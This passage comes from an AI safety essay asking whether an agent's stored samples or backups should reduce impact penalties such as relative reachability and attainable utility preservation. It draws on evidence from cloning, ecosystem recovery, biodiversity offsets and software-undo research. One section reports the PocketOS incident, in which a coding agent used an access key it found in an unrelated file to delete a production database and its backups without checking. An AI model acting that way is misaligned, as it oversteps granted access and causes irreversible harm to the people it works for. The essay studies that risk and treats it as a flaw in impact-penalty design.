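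These results suggest that an agent can't treat repeated cloning attempts as independent. In one project to clone the gaur, a wild ox, success rates varied from 0 to 11 per cent across two cell lines and the treatments applied to them. Novak and colleagues also report that a cell line that has produced healthy clones tends to do so again. For example, Dolly the sheep's cells later yielded four more healthy sheep. A bad cell line may therefore keep failing, and an agent that has frozen cells from one animal won't know whether they are a dependable source of clones or a worthless one until it tries to use them.

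The available surrogates set another limit. Among mammals, cloning with another species' eggs has produced live young only when the two lineages separated less than 6.5 million years ago. Researchers once put giant panda nuclei into rabbit eggs and transferred the embryos to a domestic cat. Rabbits separated from pandas about 94 million years ago, and cats about 55 million. An embryo developed in the cat for around ten days, but none was born. Cloning across species seems more flexible in fish and amphibians, where it has produced fertile clones from pairs of species that separated between 9 and 106 million years ago. But no laboratory has yet raised a healthy adult amphibian from an adult donor's cells.

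Novak and colleagues argue that a lack of money has held back conservation cloning more than biology has. Most projects stopped after one pregnancy or birth, and together they have produced only 38 adult clones. Some of these researchers work for Revive & Restore, an organisation that helped to clone the ferrets and horses, so they have a stake in the argument. But work on laboratory and farm animals supports it. Better control of how the egg reprograms the donor's DNA raised success rates from 1–3 per cent to 23.5 per cent in mice, and from 7 to 23.6 per cent in cattle.

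A well-funded agent could probably improve the rates for wild mammals too. It would need many eggs and surrogates to practise on, and should do so while the donor species is still alive. But the review covers few of the animals in a typical valley. All 15 kinds of animal cloned successfully for conservation are mammals, and the review names only mammals, fish and amphibians as groups for which conservation cloning is conceivable, which leaves out birds, reptiles and insects.

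### From a seed to a plant

Colossal's chief executive also compared his cell banks to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store of crop seeds in the Norwegian Arctic. Plants are much easier to bring back from seeds than animals are from cells. A seed already contains an embryo and a food supply, so it needs no egg donor or surrogate.

The vault's backups have worked in practice. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main seed collection near Aleppo in Syria and sent duplicates to Svalbard. When the civil war cut its staff off from the collection, ICARDA made the vault's first withdrawal, taking out about 38,000 samples in 2015. Its staff sowed the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, harvested new ones and began returning duplicates to Svalbard in 2017. They made further withdrawals that year and in 2019.

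ICARDA grew archived seeds into living plants and returned seeds from those plants to the archive. Conditions were close to ideal because the samples were mostly crops and their wild relatives, which staff could grow in prepared fields, and because ICARDA wanted usable seeds, not a functioning grassland.

Many forest trees can't be stored in such a vault because their seeds die when they dry out, and seeds that haven't dried out die when frozen. Wyse, Dickie and Willis (2018), in *Seed banking not an option for many threatened plants*, estimated that this applies to about a third of all tree species. Other methods, such as freezing only the embryo in liquid nitrogen, take more work for each species. An agent that collected seeds from every tree in a rainforest and put them in one freezer would lose a large part of its archive almost immediately.

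### From one animal to a population

The bucardo project could never have produced a breeding herd from its frozen cells, even with a much higher success rate, because every clone of the last bucardo would have been female. An agent that looked only at the birth rate, one in 208 transferred embryos, and treated attempts as independent would calculate a 99 per cent chance of another birth after about 960 embryos. An RR penalty based on "a living bucardo exists" would therefore be small, while one based on "a breeding herd exists" would stay at its full value.

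Colossal has a similar problem with its wolves. Two more pups brought the total to five in late 2026, and all five carry the XY chromosomes of the two male wolves that supplied their DNA. One of them developed an outwardly female body but has no functional ovaries, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026). Colossal wants a self-sustaining population and plans to use female donors next. It does not plan to release any wolves into the wild.

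The same article gives 50 donors as the "gold standard" for the founding group, though some captive breeding programmes began with 10 or 12. More founders preserve more genetic variation. Each animal carries two copies of most genes, so N unrelated founders drawn at random from a large population keep on average 1 − 1/(2N) of its heterozygosity, a standard measure of genetic variation. A gene variant that makes up a fraction f of all copies in that population is missing from all the founders with probability (1 − f)²ᴺ.

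| Founders | Heterozygosity kept | Chance of losing a variant with f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 7 (as with the ferrets) | 93% | 49% |
| 12 (as with the horses) | 96% | 29% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.6% |

A dozen founders carry most of a species' genetic variation but lack many of the rarer variants, some of which could matter when a new disease arrives. A small population then loses more variation in every generation. The horses and ferrets show that a species can recover in numbers from a dozen founders or fewer, at least when people manage the breeding.

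Sampling 50 animals of each species is a little extra work for the agent. Turning the samples into 50 living animals is much harder. The horse project had two births from 11 embryos. At that rate, producing 50 foals would take about 275 embryos, each in its own surrogate mare. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it would take 5,000. These figures are for a single species, and they assume every cell line works and every clone lives long enough to breed.

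Even a complete set of genomes leaves out some of what a population contains. Davinack and Daniels point out in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (2026) that a genome is at most a partial snapshot of one individual. It does not reproduce how variation was spread across groups, which affects how a population responds to local conditions. Good sampling could record some of this, but to restore it an agent would have to release the right animals in the right places.

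Frozen material is most useful when the population is still alive. Breeders have produced about 140 black-footed ferrets by artificial insemination, some with sperm that had been frozen for 10 to 20 years, according to *Evolving conservation*. Novak and colleagues describe a model of the threatened Oregon spotted frog in which breeders use stored founder sperm in every generation. They could then keep 90 per cent of the founders' heterozygosity for a century with 58 frogs instead of 1,826, and the cost would drop from $537 million to $21 million. These are good reasons to freeze sperm and cells, but the methods require living females.

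### What the young have to learn or acquire

Fish and frogs mostly develop without parental care, so a cloned frog might do well in a suitable pond. But many mammals and birds learn from older members of their group where to find food, when to move and what to avoid, and frozen cells don't preserve this knowledge.

Migration is the best-documented example. *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?* (Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues, 2018) compared long-established herds of bighorn sheep and moose in the American West with herds relocated to new areas. Most animals in the established herds migrated, following the spring growth of plants up the mountains. The relocated animals mostly stayed where they were at first. Their descendants began to migrate only after decades, as the herds learned the new landscape.

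These sheep and moose were normal, healthy animals with living mothers. Cloned animals would start with less, since none of the first generation would know anything about the valley. Still, the herds eventually worked out new routes, so a species that can survive long enough without this knowledge may be able to rebuild it.

Animals also depend on microbes, especially for digestion. Cell cultures are normally sterile, so a clone gets its microbes from its surrogate and surroundings. This seems to have worked for the horses, whose surrogates were close relatives with a similar diet. A clone of a species with a specialized diet might do worse if its surrogate eats something else. An agent could freeze dung and soil samples to preserve some of the microbes, but it would need more trials to show that they still work.

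### Somewhere to live and something to eat

In October 2026, Wyoming's wildlife managers reported that they could find no black-footed ferrets at Meeteetse, where people had rescued the species in the 1980s. The managers had released captive-raised ferrets there in 2016, but plague broke out in 2018 and 2019, and by 2020 surveyors could confirm only one ferret. The managers released more, including 18 in 2022, and numbers briefly recovered until plague returned in 2023. Surveyors saw one ferret in 2025 and none in 2026, after a couple of hundred hours of searching. A few could still be there, but the biologist in charge was not optimistic. The suspected causes are plague and drought (Koshmrl, 2026, *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*).

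Meeteetse had almost everything that an archive lacks: live ferrets from an experienced breeding programme, a site in their natural range, and managers who could try again when the first release failed. But ferrets depend on prairie dogs, which make up 90 per cent of their diet according to The Colorado Sun. Plague kills both animals, so adding more ferrets, cloned or not, would not solve the problem.

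Like repeated cloning from a bad cell line, the releases at Meeteetse were not independent attempts, because plague threatened every batch of ferrets.

Przewalski's horse shows that a return to the wild can succeed. The last commonly cited sighting of a wild one was in 1969. Breeders began releasing captive-bred horses in the early 1990s, and several hundred now live in free-roaming or partly free-roaming herds, from Hungary to Mongolia. The breeders used living horses, decades before anyone cloned one, and the Central Asian grasslands still existed.

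An archive can also go out of date. *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* describes gene banks as snapshots in time, an "evolutionary freeze" while nature continues to evolve. If an agent stores samples for a century, the animals it produces from them may be suited to a climate that no longer exists and lack resistance to newer diseases. The chance of reinstatement could therefore fall even if the cells stayed in perfect condition.

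### How far damaged ecosystems recover

No one has tried to rebuild an ecosystem from an archive, so the closest evidence comes from ecosystems that people damaged and then left to recover or tried to restore. Recovery is easier in these cases than in the cleared valley because seeds and animals can usually return from the surrounding land.

Even so, recovery is usually incomplete. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, combined data from 3,035 plots around the world. Compared with undisturbed ecosystems, the recovering ones had 46 to 51 per cent fewer organisms and 27 to 33 per cent less species diversity per year of recovery. The "recovery debt" is the total of these yearly shortfalls, so even an ecosystem that eventually recovers in full builds up a debt before it does. Undiscounted RR ignores this debt, and discounted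 RR includes it only as waiting time.

*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 400 studies of recovery from large disturbances such as logging, farming and oil spills. Most of the ecosystems were improving, but few had recovered completely, and improvement slowed over time. On average, active restoration was no faster or more complete than simply ending the disturbance. This comparison may be misleading, because people may choose to restore the worst sites, and few studies compared both approaches in the same place. Still, it does not support a model in which a skilled agent greatly speeds up recovery.

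A forest's recovery time depends on which property one measures. *Multidimensional tropical forest recovery* (Poorter, Craven and colleagues, 2021) estimated how long tropical forests growing back on abandoned farmland in the Americas and West Africa would take to reach 90 per cent of old-forest values. The estimates were less than 10 years for soil, a few decades for the number of tree species, and more than 120 years for total biomass and the mix of species.

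The valley example has so far assumed reinstatement in 50 years. At a yearly discount factor of 0.99, extending the wait to 120 years raises the RR penalty for clearing the valley from about 0.20 to 0.35. An agent that measured only soil fertility could count the valley as recovered after 10 years, for a penalty of about 0.05. So a designer who relies on discounting has to decide which property counts as recovery, and the choice can change the penalty sevenfold.

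### When the way back differs from the way out

Some ecosystems don't return when the cause of the damage goes away. Hysteresis is the name for this dependence on history: the conditions that would bring the old state back differ from the conditions under which it was lost. A simple model shows how it can happen. Let v be the fraction of the valley under forest, and let it change at the rate

dv/dt = r · v · (1 − v) · (v − A)

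where r sets the speed and A is a threshold between 0 and 1. If v is above A, the forest spreads until it fills the valley. If v is below A, it shrinks to nothing. One reason for such a threshold is that trees keep the ground moist and shaded, which protects seedlings from drought and fire, and a few scattered trees can't do this.

Suppose A is 0.3. A full forest that loses half its trees grows back by itself. But if an agent clears the whole valley and later replants a fifth of it, the new trees die out. To bring the forest back, the agent would have to replant more than 30 per cent of the valley at about the same time. An agent with only enough stored seed for a fifth of the valley would therefore be wrong to expect a fifth of the benefit, or to expect the trees to spread from there.

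The threshold A can depend on the climate. Suppose A is 0 when the valley gets 2,000 millimetres of rain a year and rises steadily to 1 as rainfall drops to 1,000. A standing forest survives until rainfall drops to 1,000 millimetres, but a cleared valley with only a few seedlings needs 2,000 before the forest returns. Between those figures, the valley can stay forested or bare, depending on its past. At 1,500 millimetres, the forest could have stood indefinitely, but once it's gone, the agent has to replant over half of the valley to get it back.

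These numbers are invented, but researchers expect something similar in the Amazon. According to Global Tipping Points (2023), if the rainforest shifts to a state like savannah, it would have no viable way to recover for several centuries, even if temperatures returned to current levels. Global Tipping Points also describes the loss of the Greenland ice sheet as technically reversible, but regrowing the ice would require temperatures below pre-industrial levels.

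An agent could easily misuse the phrase "technically reversible". *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific papers in which one of these concepts was important, and found that about three-quarters never defined it. Some papers used "irreversible" for changes that nothing can undo, such as extinction. Others used it for changes that would last longer than some period of interest, which could be decades or thousands of years. Ecologists tended to be vaguer about the period than climate scientists.

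To compute discounted RR, an agent that learns about recovery from the scientific literature needs the number of years to recovery, which many papers don't give.

Yellowstone National Park's willows are a well-studied and disputed case of possible hysteresis. People had killed off the park's wolves by the 1920s. Elk then heavily browsed the willows along the streams, and beavers, which need willows for food and dams, largely disappeared from the area. Without dams, the streams cut deeper channels and the surrounding ground dried out. Wildlife managers began bringing wolves back from Canada in 1995, and many people expected the willows to recover as wolves reduced the number of elk.

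In *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?*, Hobbs, Johnston and colleagues (2024) report a 20-year experiment along streams where wolves had returned. The researchers fenced elk out of some plots, built small beaver-style dams at others, and did both at a third set. Willows grew tall where they had both a fence and a dam. Without either, most stayed short, even though the wolves were back. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the loss of wolves had pushed the streams into a different stable state and that returning the wolves was not enough to reverse the change.

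In *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion, estimating that the volume of willow crowns along streams in northern Yellowstone increased by about 1,500 per cent between 2001 and 2020. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* that this volume was calculated from the willows' height, which made the analysis partly circular, and that the sites measured at the start and end were not comparable.

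The experiment seems to be stronger evidence than the survey about what limits the willows, because it changed browsing and water separately, while the survey could only observe them changing together. But the experiment covered only a few streams, and willows may have done better elsewhere in the park. Even if Ripple and colleagues are right about the whole region, recovery took more than two decades after managers returned a single missing species, and they had live, wild-born wolves to release. Starting from stored wolf cells would have required several more steps.

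### What has worked by late 2026

Results from stored material differ greatly between species that have close living relatives and species that don't. A relative counts as close if it can supply eggs and carry the young, which for mammals has so far meant that the two species diverged less than 6.5 million years ago. The results for species with close relatives also include some species that are still alive.

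| Requirement | With close living relatives | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence data | A few chosen traits edited into a relative, as in Colossal's wolves | No animal |
| Viable animal cells | Healthy clones of horses and ferrets, and two generations of ferret offspring | In mammals, early embryos only; some fish and frogs allow more distant egg donors |
| Viable seeds | Tens of thousands of crop samples regrown and stored again | The same in principle, since a seed needs no surrogate |
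| Founders | Lost variation returned to a living ferret population | No breeding population |
| Learned behaviour | Migration relearned over decades by relocated herds | No case |
| Habitat and other species | Captive-bred animals returned to the wild, with lasting herds of horses but a collapse of the ferrets at Meeteetse | No case |

Almost every success in the middle column used living animals of the same species at some stage. Of the exceptions, the bucardo comes closest to the agent's plan. It was cloned from stored cells after it had gone extinct, with living relatives as surrogates, but the clone died a few minutes after birth.

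Clearing the valley can also move a species from the middle column to the right-hand one. If a mammal and the only relative that could carry its young both live only there, the clearance removes both. The agent's freezer would still contain the same cells, but reviving the species from them would go from difficult to unprecedented. An agent that estimated the value of its archive while the forest was standing, and didn't revise the estimate for what the clearance would destroy, would overestimate that value even if its data on cloning were perfect.

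## How have promises of recovery worked out in conservation and software?

Promises of recovery have often fallen short in both conservation and software. Only about a third of schemes to offset ecological damage with gains elsewhere have reported success, and software tools that restore an earlier state sometimes erase other people's work. Requiring some proof of recovery before the damage is done limits the loss when a restoration fails, but it is slow and hasn't guaranteed full replacement.

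### Credits for restored wetlands

In the US, a developer who wants to fill in a wetland may need a permit under the Clean Water Act. The developer first has to avoid and reduce the damage as far as practicable, and may then have to compensate for the rest. A 2008 rule from the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency sets the terms for that compensation.

One way to compensate is to buy credits from a mitigation bank, a site where a company or public body restores or protects wetlands. A credit is a unit of gain, such as an acre of working marsh. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compensatory Mitigation for Losses of Aquatic Resources* (2012), a bank needs an approved plan, a secured site and financial guarantees before it sells any credits. It may then sell a limited number immediately. The regulator releases more as the site reaches milestones such as construction,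 planting and the establishment of particular plants and animals, but must hold back a "significant share" until the site fully meets its ecological standards.

These standards must be objective and verifiable, and regulators can set them by comparison with natural wetlands of the same type. Monitoring lasts at least five years, and longer for slow-growing wetlands such as swamp forest.

Suppose a bank plans to restore 100 acres of marsh and earn one credit per acre. It can sell 15 credits at the start, 15 more after construction, 20 once the plants are established and the last 50 when the marsh meets every standard. If the plants die before they are established, the bank has sold at most 30 credits. Developers may have destroyed 30 acres elsewhere in exchange for a marsh that doesn't exist, but the bank can't sell the other 70 credits, and the financial guarantees can help pay for a replacement.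 If the regulator had released every credit based on the plan alone, developers could have destroyed 100 acres.

Some agreements are stricter than the rule. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2017 DRAFT MBI EXHIBIT H* (2017), a draft for one bank, does not allow a second release until enough of the site meets its standards to cover everything sold from the first.

The rule also allows two other kinds of compensation, which rely more on promises.

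| Arrangement | Before the damage | If the restoration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation bank | Approved plan, secured site and financial guarantees; later credits wait for milestones | The regulator withholds the remaining credits |
| In-lieu fee programme | The developer pays into a fund, which can sell some "advance credits" before it has restored anything | If the fund falls behind, the regulator can direct its money to other projects |
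| Developer's own project | Approved plan and usually financial guarantees; work starts before or alongside the damage where practicable | The developer remains responsible |

A fund that sells advance credits normally has until the third full growing season after the first sale to buy land and finish the initial work. The developer may have filled in the original wetland long before then. Regulators must therefore require extra compensation for the risk when they accept such credits. They also prefer bank credits. A bank must have its plan and assurances in place before anyone can use its credits (Federal Register, 2008).

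Earlier arrangements made failure hard to detect. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *RGL 08 03 Monitoring Reports* (2008) cites a government audit in which many project files lacked the monitoring reports that permits required. It also cites a National Research Council study that found many plans stated their goals too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the projects had replaced the lost wetlands.

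Requiring proof takes time. The rule gives regulators 225 days to process a new bank. *The Time it Takes for Restoration 2024 Update* (2024), which draws on 660 banks approved between 2014 and 2023, found that regulators took another 111 days on average. Restoration companies' own work added 536 days, and work they shared with regulators added around 300. In total, it takes more than three years before a bank can sell its first credit, and the site must still meet its standards after that.

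An agent with an archive faces no such schedule under RR or AUP. The penalty drops as soon as the agent's world model predicts that the ecosystem could return, which is like releasing all 100 credits when the plan is approved. The comparison is limited because a bank restores one site so that a developer can damage another, which makes sense when the two are similar. If the valley has species that live nowhere else, no second site can replace it.

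The wetland rule accounts for part of this problem. For bogs, springs and other wetlands that are difficult to replace, it favours improving or protecting existing ones as compensation, because this is more certain to work than creating new ones. Maron, von Hase and colleagues argue in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* that when nobody knows how to restore a rare species or habitat, developers should avoid damaging it, because an offset isn't feasible.

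### How much offsets have replaced

An offset is a gain in one place that compensates for damage in another. Most offset policies aim for at least "no net loss", meaning the gains equal the damage. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* searched 15,715 articles and found 32 reports of observed ecological results, covering more than 300,000 hectares of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets reported no net loss, mainly in wetlands.

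Even this figure may be too generous, because most of the studies measured area, which counts a hectare of reeds the same as a hectare of species-rich marsh. A smaller comparison, SNAPP's *Local conditions and policy design*, looked at national compensation policies in four countries and found that all of them fell short of no net loss.

Maron and colleagues report that most of the wetland area gained through US mitigation banking probably wouldn't have appeared without it. But losses still exceeded gains by an average of 1,600 acres a year, and nobody could assess whether the new wetlands were as good as the old ones. The concentration of successes in wetlands fits the idea that requiring proof helps, but it doesn't establish it, because the global review didn't compare credits released after milestones with credits sold on a promise, and wetlands may be easier to restore than old forests.

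The weakest results come from "avoided loss" offsets, in which a developer protects existing habitat that someone might otherwise have destroyed. The same global review found no evidence that these offsets had achieved no net loss, according to a 2019 article by its researchers for the World Economic Forum. They think this is mainly because people overestimated the danger to the protected land. In New South Wales and Victoria, Australia, avoided-loss offsets produced little or no extra benefit, while offsets that increased vegetation on sparsely vegetated land produced some benefit.

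A small error in estimating the danger can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer clears 10 hectares of forest and protects another 100, assuming that those 100 hectares would otherwise have had a 10 per cent chance of being cleared. The protection then saves 10 hectares on average, which makes up for the clearing. If the real chance was 1 per cent, it saves only one hectare on average, and the region has a net loss of nine.

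The developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a higher figure means a smaller offset. The estimate comes from someone with a stake in it, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, an agent with an inaction baseline incurs a smaller penalty for clearing the valley if its model predicts that the valley would have burned anyway.

Sometimes the protected forest really is in danger. Deforestation in one region of Madagascar was so fast that a large mine was on track to achieve no net loss of forest by protecting other forests. But the mine prevented only about as much clearing as it caused, so the region still ended up with less forest than before. Nobody could evaluate the effect on the many animals and plants that the mine's plan covered.

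Maron and colleagues defend offsets against the charge that they are unusually ineffective. Offsets have a stricter definition of success than most conservation work. A new nature reserve, for example, doesn't have to save a fixed number of hectares, so people rarely say it failed. In one analysis of many studies, conservation measures of all kinds improved outcomes in only about two-thirds of cases. Independent evaluations of carbon credits for protecting forests have commonly found shortfalls of 75 per cent or more.

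But a failed offset does more harm than a failed reserve. When a reserve fails, people lose the money and the benefit they hoped for. With a failed offset, they also lose the habitat that the developer destroyed in exchange for it, and regulators might have refused permission had they known the offset would fail. Likewise, an archive's failure matters more if the archive reduced an agent's penalty and so helped to justify the clearance.

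According to the same review, releasing animals where their species has died out can count as an offset under good practice, but captive breeding alone doesn't, and neither does research. By that standard, frozen cells wouldn't count either, since they are further from a wild population than a captive herd is.

### Undoing what a software agent did

Software should be an easier case, since a program can copy a file perfectly and put the copy back in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, examined when an AI agent's actions really can be undone, and set three requirements for exact restoration:

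- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is responsible for the change can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes might meet the first requirement even if nobody has permission to reverse them. Deleting a public message can fail the third, because people may already have read it.

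Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect (R0), restorable (R1), compensable at a limited cost (R2), hard to recover from (R3) and irreversible (R4). They applied these labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 31 restorable and 115 irreversible.

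Even the label "restorable" was doubtful. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 with that label, and agreed with it for only one, giving the other 30 a more serious rating. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the disagreement also came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, but two of the three requirements depend on those details.

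### When a perfect restoration destroys something

The experiments tested particular ways of undoing an action. In the first, the researchers' software saved a copy of a text file, and then an agent edited the file. In some cases another person then made a legitimate edit. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's change on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four.

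| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | Agent's edit removed; later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | No restoration; later work kept |

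In a fourth situation the software couldn't save a copy, so it withheld the edit. With that, the experiment produced 48 results.

Restoring the whole file always recovered the starting state exactly, which made it the most successful method by that measure. It was also the only method that destroyed anyone's work.

The second experiment used six tools for Git, which records versions of files, and SQLite, a small database system. Waghmare and Sufi tried 16 situations with two sample texts each, then repeated all 32 trials and got the same results. Git's usual undo command reversed an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). During an unfinished merge of two versions, the command restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the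 agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if someone had since added a row to the table, that row was deleted too. Deleting a table with automatic numbering also left an empty internal table behind. When the agent changed an existing value, the tool made the change permanent before it returned, so a later "rollback" command had nothing to reverse. The researchers could restore the old value if they had saved it beforehand, and their safeguard prevented the restoration from overwriting a newer change that someone else had made to the same row.

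Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details that its name doesn't reveal. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which handles formatted text.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific claims, using small local examples in which people took turns editing. The results show how recovery can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. They still pose a difficulty for RR. In the valley, suppose people build farms on the cleared land over the next 20 years. Restoring the forest would remove the farms, but R(3; 1), the reachability of the intact ecosystem from the cleared valley, would be just as high as if the land had stood empty.

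Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar set of classes to study how well an agent can adapt when its user changes the instructions partway through. They prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning method can satisfy them in full. If the action is compensable, some loss is unavoidable, and better planning can reduce only the rest, such as discarded work. In tests with simulated tools, their method matched the quality of starting again from scratch while wasting about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

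Those tests gave each tool its correct class in advance. Zhai and colleagues list creating a file as exactly reversible because the agent can delete the file. Waghmare and Sufi's table with the extra row suggests that such a label should apply only until someone else adds something.

One response is to have the agent ask a person before taking any action that isn't easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which included attacks on the agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing. The difference came entirely from treating web page fetches as possible leaks. In the 1,209 runs without attacks, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more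 than the simpler rule. At about three requests for every two runs, a busy person might start approving them without looking.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between tasks. It finds that the works focus more on accumulating and retrieving these records than on governing or recovering them, and it describes rollback as the rarest capability in the records' life cycle.

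### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

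A single command deleted the data in nine seconds, with no confirmation required. Abdelwahab reproduces the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the hosting company Railway. The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, an arrangement Crane called "a copy in the same blast radius".

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. But if this one is right, the agent made the mistake at the centre of the backup loophole by acting on an untested prediction that the damage would be small.

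More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars whose reservations no longer existed, and Crane spent the day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record dated 27 April, lists significant data loss.

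The data was then recovered, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told Crane about the recovery on 27 April, and that the company said it keeps separate backups for disasters. Railway also changed its system so that data deleted by a command of this kind stays recoverable for 48 hours, as data deleted through its website already did.

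The agent and its victim both misjudged whether the deletion could be reversed. The agent apparently thought it was harmless, and for three days the victim had reason to think it was permanent. Neither knew where the copies were or who could use them.

The incident also fails two of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, even though the data survived. PocketOS couldn't restore the data without Railway's help, and outsiders had already suffered from the loss. PocketOS also couldn't safely replace its whole database with the recovered one. It had been running on the old copy, so a full replacement would have erased any bookings made since the deletion.

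### Backups as a licence

An archive could also do harm by making people more willing to accept destruction. On 7 April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf. The IUCN Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) calls the animals a "genetic proxy". On the day of the announcement, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department oversees endangered species protection, compared the endangered species list to the Hotel California, writing that "once a species enters, they never leave".

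According to Futurism's *Conservation Consternation*, Burgum wrote that 97 per cent of listed species stay on the list, and blamed a focus on regulation instead of innovation. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because species also leave the list by going extinct. Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes* quotes Burgum's hope that de-extinction would lead to a future where "populations are never at risk", and reports that he had courted a de-extinction company as governor of North Dakota.

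Two days later, Burgum told department employees that people in anguish about losing a species now had a chance to bring it back. "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal," he said, according to Scientific American's *The Dire Wolf Hoopla Hides the Real Story*.

The department was already trying to loosen protection before Colossal's announcement. Salon (2025) reports that on the day of the announcement, the department sent the White House a proposal to remove "harm" from the definition of what people may not do to an endangered species. Officials must have prepared the proposal earlier, so the dire wolf publicity can't have prompted it. At most, the prospect of revival gave Burgum another argument for the change. The department's 2026 agreement with Colossal to freeze samples doesn't itself remove any protection.

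Economists call this kind of risk moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when they expect something to limit the consequences. In *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, Lean, Latham and colleagues (2025) tested for it among members of the public. They described actions likely to cause an extinction, and in some scenarios promised that scientists would later bring the species back. The promise did not make people more likely to accept the extinction, but those who thought de-extinction could really resurrect a species were more likely to accept losing one.

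That second result is only an association. Believing in revival might make extinction seem less serious, but people who already care less about extinction might find revival easier to believe in. The study also used imagined cases in which participants had nothing to gain, so a mining company or a minister under pressure to approve a mine might respond differently.

The evidence on offsets, where developers do have money at stake, is mixed. Maron and colleagues report that offsetting quickly became more common than avoiding damage in Australia and North America. Offsets also give developers and planners more room to negotiate, which may allow projects that planners would once have rejected. But studies in New South Wales and Florida found no link between introducing offset policies and the rate of ecological harm. When developers could use software to see how much each layout would cost them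 in offsets, their final plans did much less damage than their first ones.

The software result suggests that price matters. An expensive offset can discourage damage if the developer has to pay for it, whereas an archive adds almost nothing to an AUP agent's penalty.

An agent also differs from the people in Lean and colleagues' study, who could hear the promise of recovery and still object to the extinction because they cared about more than whether the species could return. RR and AUP don't measure anything beyond that kind of recoverability.

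Supporters of de-extinction say that reviving species need not compete with protecting existing ones. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, told the Chicago Tribune (*The ‘return’ of an extinct wolf is not the answer*, 2025) that de-extinction was "one of many tools" against the loss of biodiversity and not an "either/or" question. Hysolli, in *Should We Bring Species Back From Extinction?*, argues that protecting what remains is no longer enough, and that delay makes it harder to obtain the genetic material needed to revive species.

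In an article for general readers, Lean and Latham write that their results don't support the claim that de-extinction necessarily creates moral hazard. But they ask advocates to be clear about what de-extinction can't do. They cite a European project that calls its cattle "aurochs 2.0" to avoid suggesting that the extinct aurochs has returned.

Hysolli's point about delay is a good reason to collect samples while a species is still alive. That reason applies equally in a valley nobody plans to clear, since fire or disease could still kill the last members of a species there.

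## How could a penalty credit only demonstrated reinstatement?

A designer can want an agent to collect samples but refuse to lower its penalty for them until someone has restored an ecosystem from similar samples. Six rules would at least partly achieve this, but none is enough alone. The best arrangement gives no credit for untested archives and lowers the penalty only as far as completed restorations justify, counting only those that people carried out without the agent. Researchers have published parts of this arrangement for other purposes, but nobody appears to have proposed or tested the whole for archives, so the figures below come from applying the definitions of RR and AUP to the valley.

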